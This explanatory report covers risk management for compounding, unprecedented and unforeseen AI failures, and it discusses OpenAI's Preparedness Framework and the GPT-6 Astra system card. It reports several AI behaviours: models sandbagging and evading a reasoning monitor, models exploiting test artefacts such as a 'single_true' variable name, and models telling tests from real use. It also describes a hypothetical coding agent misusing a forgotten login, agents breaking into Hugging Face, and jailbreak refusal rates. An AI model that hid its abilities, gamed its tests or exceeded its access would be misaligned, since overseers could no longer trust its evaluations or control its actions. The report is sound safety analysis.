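# Managing AI failures that compound, have no precedent or are hard to foresee

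## Risk management and three kinds of failure that strain it

Risk management is the organised effort to identify how an activity could cause harm, judge how likely and how serious that harm would be, and reduce the risk to a level that the people responsible will accept. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear operators all practise some version of it. AI companies adopted it more recently, mainly for general-purpose systems, which can write text, produce software and do many other jobs for many kinds of user. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate these systems and were written for narrower ones.

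Risk management relies on past experience. An insurer can price car insurance because accidents are common, similar to one another and well recorded. Three kinds of failure are harder to estimate this way. In a compounding failure, several faults occur together or trigger one another, and the harm exceeds what each would do alone. An unprecedented failure is one that people have imagined but that has not happened, so nobody can observe how often it occurs. An unforeseen failure has a cause or course that was missing from the analysis, either because nobody could have known about it or because nobody looked.

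### Risk as three questions

Engineers commonly use a definition of risk that goes back to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Under this definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), made up of the scenario, its probability and the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets.

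In an invented example, a mid-sized firm gives a coding agent write access to its systems. A coding agent is a language model that programs over many steps with little supervision, reading and editing files, running commands and acting on the results. The firm's first list, with made-up numbers, might look like this.

| What can go wrong | How often | Damage each time |
|---|---|---|
| A change by the agent stops the software from running | 20 times a year | $500 |
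| The agent copies a password into code that outsiders can read | Once in 10 years | $100,000 |
| The agent deletes the customer database and the backup does not restore | Once in 200 years | $2 million |
| Anything else | ? | ? |

Multiplying across any of the first three rows gives $10,000 a year. A manager who defined risk as probability times consequence would therefore rank them equal. Kaplan and Garrick reject that definition because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. They prefer a curve that shows how often losses reach or exceed each level of damage. This firm should expect to lose $500 or more about twenty times a year, $100,000 or more about once a decade, and $2 million once in two centuries. Kaplan and Garrick regard the whole curve as the risk, and averaging it loses most of the information.

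They also distinguish risk from hazard, the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it carries great risk in a rowboat but little in a liner, because the liner acts as a safeguard. Likewise, the agent's write access is a hazard, and a working backup is a safeguard. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk, and more safeguards can reduce it but never bring it to zero.

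The last row of the table addresses an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics had said that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover infinitely many possibilities. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added an "other" category for everything that nobody had thought of. They argued that analysts can estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in. Analysts always have at least the evidence that nothing in the category has happened yet, because anything that had happened would have its own row.

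The value of that evidence depends on the length of the record. If unlisted failures occur at random about once in ten years, the firm has a 90% chance (e^−0.1) of getting through its first year without one, so a clean first year hardly distinguishes that rate from a far lower one. The procedure also estimates only frequency. It leaves the damage column blank, and a record without events contains no data to fill it.

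### The five steps

Organisations build the three questions into a longer process. A widely used version comes from ISO 31000:2018, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard. Ziosi and colleagues follow its structure and divide the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

In planning, the firm decides what the exercise covers (the code, the customer database, the system that releases new versions) and lists the uses it intends and the misuses it can foresee. It also sets a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as less than one chance in a thousand per year of permanently losing the customer database. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and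 landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The AI companies covered in the paper had instead set capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do.

Identification covers the first question. The firm talks to its programmers, reads about accidents elsewhere and fills in the left-hand column. Analysis covers the other two. Suppose that in a trial of 2,000 tasks the agent tries four times to run a destructive command on the wrong database, a rate of 0.2%. The engineers then estimate how often the firm's safeguards would let such a command through and how much the loss would cost. If they cannot justify a number, they can use a range or a word such as "likely" or "severe".

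Evaluation compares the estimate with the limit. The estimate of one in 200 is five times the limit of one in a thousand, so the agent cannot go live as it stands. Mitigation then changes the setup so that the agent works on a copy of the database, a person approves each release and somebody rehearses restoring the backup. The firm repeats the analysis until the estimate falls below the limit. ISO calls mitigation "treatment", a term that also covers passing the risk to someone else, such as an insurer. Insurance would compensate the firm but would not bring back the customers' data. Ziosi and colleagues say "mitigation" because they count only measures that make harm less likely or less severe.

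### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

A figure such as one in 200 combines two kinds of uncertainty. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains the difference with a die. If the die is known to be balanced, we know the chance of each face but can't predict the next throw. This chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are in doubt. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Throwing the die many times reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that the two typically occur together in practice.

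Readers cannot tell from a probability alone whether it reflects randomness or a lack of knowledge. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) compares an ordinary coin with one that nobody may inspect. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50% for both, but ten heads in a row should barely change the first estimate and greatly change the second. Kaplan and Garrick handle this by treating the frequency as uncertain. Instead of "once in 200 years", the firm would say it is 90% confident that the rate is no higher than once in 50 years. The single curve becomes a family of curves, one for each level of confidence.

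Experiments can fail to reveal a hazard. Until about 1960, according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, it was accepted knowledge that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they used too little gas, and later trials with larger volumes showed that it was wrong. Tests of AI can miss hazards for a different reason. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

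That possibility can push a problem into deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. Suppose one engineer at the firm thinks the agent's errors are random, so a trial samples them fairly. Her colleague suspects that the agent behaves more carefully when it detects a trial. A trial without errors supports her low estimate of the risk but gives him almost no evidence, and running another thousand similar tasks will not settle their disagreement. Kaplan and Garrick would still want a probability from each engineer, because they regard probability as the right tool when data are scarce. Other analysts use decision methods that do not need an agreed probability.

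### What each kind of failure does to the analysis

Compounding failures do most of their damage to the second question. Suppose two safeguards stand between the agent and a destructive command, an automatic permission check and a human reviewer, and each misses one bad command in 100 when the firm tests it alone. If the misses are independent, both safeguards fail together once in 10,000. But the general rule, as Paté-Cornell gives it, is

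p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A).

If the reviewer has come to trust the check and approves half of the bad commands it misses, the second factor is 0.5 and the answer becomes one in 200, fifty times worse. The firm could carefully measure each safeguard separately and never find that number.

Combinations of faults also make the other two questions harder to answer. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, more than most teams will write down. The damage from a combination can also be far greater than the sum of the damage from each fault. If the database is deleted and the backup works, the firm loses an hour or so. A broken backup does no harm on a day when nobody needs it. If both happen together, the firm loses its customer records.

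The firm can at least write a row for an unprecedented failure. Suppose somebody imagines the agent planting a concealed flaw in the firm's product in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it, and no agent in use has ever done so. The engineers can describe the event and make a fair guess at the damage, but they cannot estimate the likelihood for the middle column, because the record is short, contains no such events, and may come from older versions of the agent. Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

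An unforeseen failure has no row at all. For example, the machine where the firm tests its software holds a forgotten login to a supplier's network. While trying to make a failing test pass, the agent finds the login and changes a setting on the supplier's side, and the supplier's other customers lose service. The risk team had listed nothing like this. Without an answer to the first question, the second and third can't be answered either. The evaluation step then compares an incomplete total with the limit, and nothing in the result shows that a part is missing.

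### Black swans and perfect storms

These distinctions draw heavily on *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, in which Paté-Cornell (2012) complained that people in industry and government used both images as excuses to wait for an accident before doing anything about a risk. She used the perfect storm to represent uncertainty that comes from chance, and the black swan to represent uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The original perfect storm formed when three weather systems converged off New England and did far more damage than they would have done one after another. Compounding failures are similar, although the faults in engineered systems are often linked and don't coincide purely by chance. Failures that have no precedent or are hard to foresee are closer to black swans.

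Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that surprises someone, given what that person knows and believes. He divides black swans further into events unknown to everybody, events unknown to the analysts but known to others, and events that the analysts considered but judged too improbable to expect. The first two types correspond to the two ways in which a failure can be unforeseen. The third fits less neatly because the analysts did identify the event. An unprecedented failure can still easily end up there, because analysts have to give it a probability without a record to go on and may choose a very small one, then move on to the next risk.

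Authors also disagree about how to classify combinations of events. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, whose report names Aven as a key contributor, uses "perfect storm" only for combinations whose parts experts understand well enough to calculate the odds, as they do with extreme waves. It uses "black swan" for combinations that no analysis had identified. Its example is the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew misread a pressure test and missed data showing that fluid was entering the well; then the system for diverting gas could not cope, and the device meant to cut and seal the pipe failed. Any driller's list of risks would have included a blowout, but probably none included this sequence, so the accident was both compounding and unforeseen. However, Paté-Cornell notes that the people involved had ignored several earlier near misses, events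 that could have caused serious harm but did not.

So the kinds overlap, and calling a failure "unforeseen" is incomplete without saying who did not foresee it. Kaplan and Garrick write that risk "depends upon who is looking". Their example is a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, not knowing that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. The firm's forgotten login is similar, because the network engineer who set it up could have quickly told the risk team about it.

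Whether an event counts as a surprise also depends on the scale and time at which it is judged. An accident with a probability of one in 10,000 on a single oil installation has a probability of about one in 100 across a hundred of them, so it can astonish the crew involved and still be roughly what an analyst of the whole industry expected. Thekdi and Aven (2023) observe in *Risk science applied to major risk events in history* that, in hindsight, many events labelled unforeseeable seem to have been foreseeable. That may mean that nobody looked, or only that causes are easier to identify once the outcome is known. Telling which requires evidence of what particular people knew before the event and what they could have learned by asking.

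## How AI developers sort and measure risks

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, decide in advance which failures they will test for. Many of them publish these decisions in a frontier safety framework. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI lists a few risk categories and sets capability thresholds in each. It tests its models against these thresholds and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. The framework is a useful example because OpenAI has since applied it to a model that crossed one of its highest thresholds.

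### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, meaning harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives most attention to what it calls Tracked Categories. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm.
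- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level defined above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could undo it.

The three capabilities that qualify are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The first version also listed persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the second because it did not fit the criteria. The company also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a lower tier, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

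That lower tier consists of Research Categories, which could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. Besides nuclear and radiological threats, it includes long-range autonomy, replication without human help, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means performing differently in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories, and it lists possible responses. If a model sandbags, for example, testers could look for a way to overcome it or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

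An unprecedented failure can get onto the main list because none of the criteria requires that the harm has happened before, but an unforeseen one cannot, since nobody has traced a causal path to it. Risks on the main list must also be measurable, so a severe and plausible risk that is hard to test goes to the research tier, where OpenAI sets no High or Critical threshold. As a result, the risks with the poorest measurements also have the weakest obligations.

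OpenAI defines and tests its risk categories one at a time, so it gives little attention to failures that compound. It does describe one combination, in which a model with strong cyber abilities that could also act for long periods without direction might get around the company's isolation and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit all the other risks.

### From a risk to a threshold

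For each tracked category, OpenAI's staff write a threat model, an account of who or what could cause the harm and how. They then describe an AI ability that would make the harm meaningfully more likely. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the threat models. An ability meets the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

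| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
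| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

All six entries are about what a model can do or how much it speeds up work, and none gives a probability of harm. The firm with the coding agent could write a similar rule about how skilfully its agent can issue destructive commands. That skill would be easier to test than the chance of losing the customer database, but the firm's goal is to protect the database.

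### Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the capability being tested. If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. The group then judges all the evidence together.

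OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model Astra, includes four tests for the High biological threshold. OpenAI hypothesizes that the main barrier for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
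| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on and obscure knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refuses many of these questions, and a refusal may hide knowledge that an attacker could extract. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper estimate. On the 60-question test, this moves the equivalent of 16 questions from wrong to right, which raises the number of thresholds Astra passes from two to three out of four. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

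The thresholds are fairly rough. Three of them are the 80th-percentile scores of groups of 36, 19 and 12 experts. With 12 experts, that percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are saturated, meaning models now score so highly that the results no longer show differences in their ability.

For the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI used four tasks that stand in for designing a new threat, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra fell short on all four, but OpenAI calls the passing scores preliminary and says most were difficult to set. OpenAI also retired an older test in which the model chose among five candidate proteins. Some interim versions of the model had inferred that only one answer was right because a variable's name included "single_true".

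The cybersecurity evidence was much stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training, because in one task it failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test that the company built from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate test led by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

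OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September, and no single score decided it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible way to handle epistemic uncertainty, but it only helps with thresholds that somebody has already defined.

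All of these results also assume that testers drew out most of what the model can do. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound, because better prompts or tools may reveal more. Sandbagging, a risk from the research tier, could make the results understate a model's abilities even further in every tracked category. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that it held back in the tests above. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

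### What follows when a model crosses one

Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. Staff write a report that lists the ways harm could occur, matches each to safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work and assesses the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

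The safeguards depend on the category. High biological capability calls for tighter security and protection against misuse. High cyber capability also calls for protection against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, criticised the company for making cyber the only category that triggers protection against misalignment. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response for any model at High or above, but it places that response in the research tier.

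The same commentary objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. For these, the framework mostly required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI was still deciding on those safeguards in August 2026, while it prepared Astra, a Critical model, for release. It delayed parts of Astra's development while it isolated its research systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and expanded its monitoring. On 1 September, it judged the safeguards sufficient and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

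Its published evidence included a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk also depends on how many attackers try, how often they try again and how much the other safeguards catch. If an attacker can rewrite a prompt fifty times, the model's weakest point matters more than its average refusal rate.

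OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It says it would do so only if the overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is due for revision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Astra's system card, published two weeks later, still used the 2025 thresholds.

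### Other lists, and the duty to look beyond them

The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI applies both of its documents to its most capable models, but the lists differ.

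| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Level of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident |
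| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Included as manipulation, with no settled risk tiers |
| Self-improvement | A category of its own | Part of loss of control |

For cyber and biological threats, OpenAI uses almost the same wording for its upper tiers as for High and Critical. The differences are mostly in what counts as serious enough to include, so a list of categories reflects the document's purpose as well as the technology's dangers.

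The EU Code requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess the four risks in the right-hand column. It goes further than OpenAI's five criteria by also requiring a process to identify other systemic risks, considering possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. OpenAI describes such a process, which draws on its own research, outside experts and governments and currently arrives at the same four categories. OpenAI also defines the risks in question as including those that are "foreseeable and material". A duty to search for other risks can bring in people with different knowledge, which helps more with failures that nobody at the company has thought of than with failures that nobody anywhere could describe.

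Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. These cover misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the acceleration of AI research. DeepMind also describes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

Anthropic originally used the same approach. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the first *Responsible Scaling Policy* paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic replaced it with a substantially different third version in February 2026. The main sections of version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover a roadmap for safety work and Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review.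 In version 3.2, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

The writers of a risk report can discuss anything they think relevant, including combinations of failures that fall between categories, while a threshold covers only the ability it describes. But outsiders can check more easily whether a company kept a promise tied to a threshold than whether its report was thoughtful enough.

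### From measuring capability to measuring risk

People use "quantified risk assessment" to describe measurements of capability as well as measurements of risk. Astra's 55.8% on the virology test measures capability. A risk measurement would be a statement such as "the model adds one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people", which a company could compare with a risk threshold. OpenAI writes that it estimates both severity and probability for three of its four regulatory categories, and that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It gives figures for deaths and damage to define which harms count, but none for an acceptable probability.

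To get from a test score to a probability of harm, analysts need a model of what happens in between. An event tree starts with an event and follows it forward, splitting at each point where things could go differently. For example, a tree could start with criminals using an AI model to attack mid-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays.

| | Without the model | With the model |
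|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 250 | 400 |
| Attackers get into the network | 10% | 15% |
| They reach the important machines | 40% | 50% |
| They lock the files before anyone stops them | 40% | 50% |
| Successful attacks a year | 4 | 15 |
| Harm per successful attack | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected harm a year | $12 million | $45 million |

With the model, the calculation is 400 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 million. The expected harm nearly quadruples, even though no row above the successes rises by more than 60%. Tests of cyber capability might help estimate the three percentages, but they are much less useful for estimating how many criminals will try or how much each attack will cost.

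In this example, the model adds $33 million a year in harm. If a regulator had set a risk threshold of $20 million, the developer could not release the model without more safeguards. Blocking enough accounts to bring attempts back down to 250 would reduce the added harm to about $16 million, which is below the threshold. A threshold based only on capability would not reflect this reduction, because the model's capability would be the same.

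A fault tree works backwards from a harmful event to its possible causes. Suppose attackers can get into a network through a deceptive email, which works 6% of the time, or through an outdated program, which works 10% of the time. Either is enough, so analysts connect them with an "or" gate. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.94 × 0.90), or about 15%, which is the figure in the table. An "and" gate joins causes that must all be present, as when a firm loses its data for good only if attackers lock the files and the backup fails. As with the coding agent's permission check and human reviewer, analysts can simply multiply the probabilities only if the causes are independent.

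A Bayesian network is more flexible than an event tree. It represents each uncertain quantity as a point, with arrows showing which quantities affect which others. Suppose half of the targeted firms have good security and half have poor security. Attackers get into 5% of the well-protected firms and 25% of the others, which averages 15%. Once inside, they reach the important machines in 20% of the well-protected firms and 80% of the others, which averages 50%. But a firm that attackers have entered has an 83% chance of having poor security, up from 50%. The attackers' chance of reaching the important machines is therefore 70%, and an event tree that uses the simple average of 50% understates it.

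All three methods still need numbers to start from. Suppose each of the five inputs in the ransomware example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If every error pushed the result in the same direction, the $45 million estimate could be anywhere from about $1.4 million to $1.4 billion. Independent errors would partly cancel out and give a range of roughly $10 million to $210 million. Even within the narrower range, the true figure could be above or below many of the limits a regulator might choose.

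In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they cause.

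Their models use scores on two tests of cyber ability, Cybench and BountyBench, as inputs. Human experts estimated what a given score would mean for the other quantities. They did this through a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see the group's reasoning and revise. The researchers also had language models act as experts. To combine the estimates, they used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range of estimates and calculates the result. This produces a distribution of results instead of a single answer.

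SaferAI found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, but the reason for the increase varied by type of attack. Knowing the reason helps developers choose safeguards, because blocking accounts does more against a rise in attempts, while better defences at the target do more against a higher success rate. The researchers say their estimates carry significant uncertainty, but they defend publishing them because experts who disagree can point to the exact number they would change.

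Another weakness of the approach, besides its reliance on expert judgement, is that tests cannot distinguish between models that reach the top of the scale. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests for this reason, and Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench means that a stronger model could not score higher. A risk model linked to a saturated test would give the same risk estimate for both models, so researchers would have to collect new expert estimates for each harder test.

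### The case for fixed categories and the case against

A company cannot test for everything, and fixed categories concentrate its scarce experts on the largest harms. OpenAI gives this as its reason for the high bar in its definition of severe harm, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* says the framework's second version focuses more sharply on specific risks. Stable categories also make it possible to compare models. OpenAI ran the same tests on Astra and Sol, and Astra refused more jailbreaks. A threshold written in 2025 is also harder to explain away in 2026. OpenAI had to say publicly that Astra met its Critical definition, whereas a company with no written definition could have just called the same results impressive.

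*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, argues that concluding from such tests that a model is safe depends on assumptions that developers often leave unstated. The developer must have thought of all the relevant threats, the test tasks must be good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI under present conditions, believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to require a justification and to stop development where the justification is inadequate.

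OpenAI acknowledges that its test results for Astra are a lower bound on ability, and that its biological design tasks are less dangerous substitutes for the real thing. More testing can reduce both gaps. But OpenAI's approach also depends on the list of threats being complete, and adding virology questions won't reveal a missing category. A defender of the frameworks could fairly reply that no method can prove a list complete, so a strict version of MIRI's requirement would prevent almost any development. The criticism still limits what a company can claim, because passing the tests is evidence against particular harms by particular routes and falls well short of showing that a model is safe.

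Outside groups that grade AI companies' safety practices have also given them low marks. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries, with results from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new research. Almost all of them lacked numerical limits on risk and a systematic way to look for unknown risks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. The winter 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential harm.

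Both organisations favour stricter regulation, and their choice of criteria affects the scores. SaferAI's percentages are also based on what companies wrote down, so a company could improve its grade without making its models any safer. The finding that the frameworks lack a search for unknown risks depends less on scoring, because it follows from how the frameworks work. OpenAI's first criterion for tracking a risk, for example, is that somebody can already explain how it would happen.

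In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

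## When several safeguards fail together

Refusals, monitoring and restricted access protect OpenAI's model Astra in layers, an arrangement that older safety-critical industries call defence in depth. Every layer has gaps, which the designers hope another layer will cover. The protection therefore depends on how often the layers fail together.

### Why multiplication needs independence

Suppose the firm with the coding agent adds a second AI model to review commands, alongside its permission check and human reviewer. Like the other two, the model misses one bad command in 100. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one safeguard doesn't change the chance that the others miss, one bad command in a million gets past all three. If the misses are linked, the rate could be anything up to one in 100.

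Engineers often correct for this with the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause common to the whole group. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. If beta is 5%, the common cause occurs in 0.05 × 0.01 of cases, or 5 in 10,000. The other failures are still independent, and they coincide in fewer than one in a million cases (0.0095³). The total is therefore about 5 in 10,000, some 500 times the original estimate.

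Almost all of that risk comes from the common cause, which changes what the firm should spend money on. Halving the independent failures of every safeguard would make no visible difference to the total risk, while cutting beta from 5% to 1% would reduce it to a fifth.

Safeguards can also fail together without any shared breakdown, because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 1% of bad commands on average. If 1% of bad commands look exactly like routine maintenance and each safeguard misses half of these, it must miss about 0.5% of the rest. If the safeguards are independent within each group, one in 800 bad commands (0.01 × 0.5³) will look like maintenance and get past all three. The easier commands add only about one in 8 million.

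| Assumption (each safeguard misses 1% on average) | All three fail together | With a fourth safeguard like the others |
|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 5% of failures have a common cause | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% of situations are hard | About 1 in 800 | About 1 in 1,600 |

An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would get the same result in all three rows. To tell the rows apart, the firm has to send bad commands through the whole set of safeguards and count joint failures. At a joint failure rate of one in 2,000, it would need about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The test would also need to include the hard commands, which the firm's staff are least likely to think of.

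### How safeguards come to fail together

The beta-factor model describes common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards. At the firm, the permission check and the backup system might both depend on the same login service. When that service is down, the check lets everything through and the backup doesn't run.

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a permission check starts raising false alarms, and a human reviewer who gets 400 of them in one morning begins approving commands in bulk. Cascades can also run through a group of AI agents. Suppose a planning agent mistakes the live database for a test copy. A coding agent writes the script it asks for, which deletes everything, and a reviewing agent approves the script because it matches the plan. Only the first agent made a mistake, but the other two acted on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*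 (Hammond et al., 2025) lists such network effects among the main risk factors when many agents interact. Agents can pass on plans as well as errors, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Safeguards can also weaken gradually. The reviewer spends less time on each command, people add exceptions to the permission check, and nobody updates the reviewing model. If each safeguard's miss rate rises from 1% to 5% over a year, the chance that all three fail together becomes 125 times as high, even if they stay independent. They may well decline for the same reason, such as pressure to release software faster.

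Finally, acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one even if no safeguard fails. Suppose a regulator allows each of five risk categories a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a disaster, and a model only just meets each limit. If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about one in 200 per year. If they are linked, that chance is lower, but a year with one disaster is more likely to have several. A cyberattack that closes hospitals during an epidemic would kill more people than the same attack in a normal year, and a company that scores cyber and biological risks separately would not count the extra deaths.

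### Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan involved both a common cause and a cascade. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's connection to the electricity grid. The first layers of defence worked. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started up to power the cooling systems.

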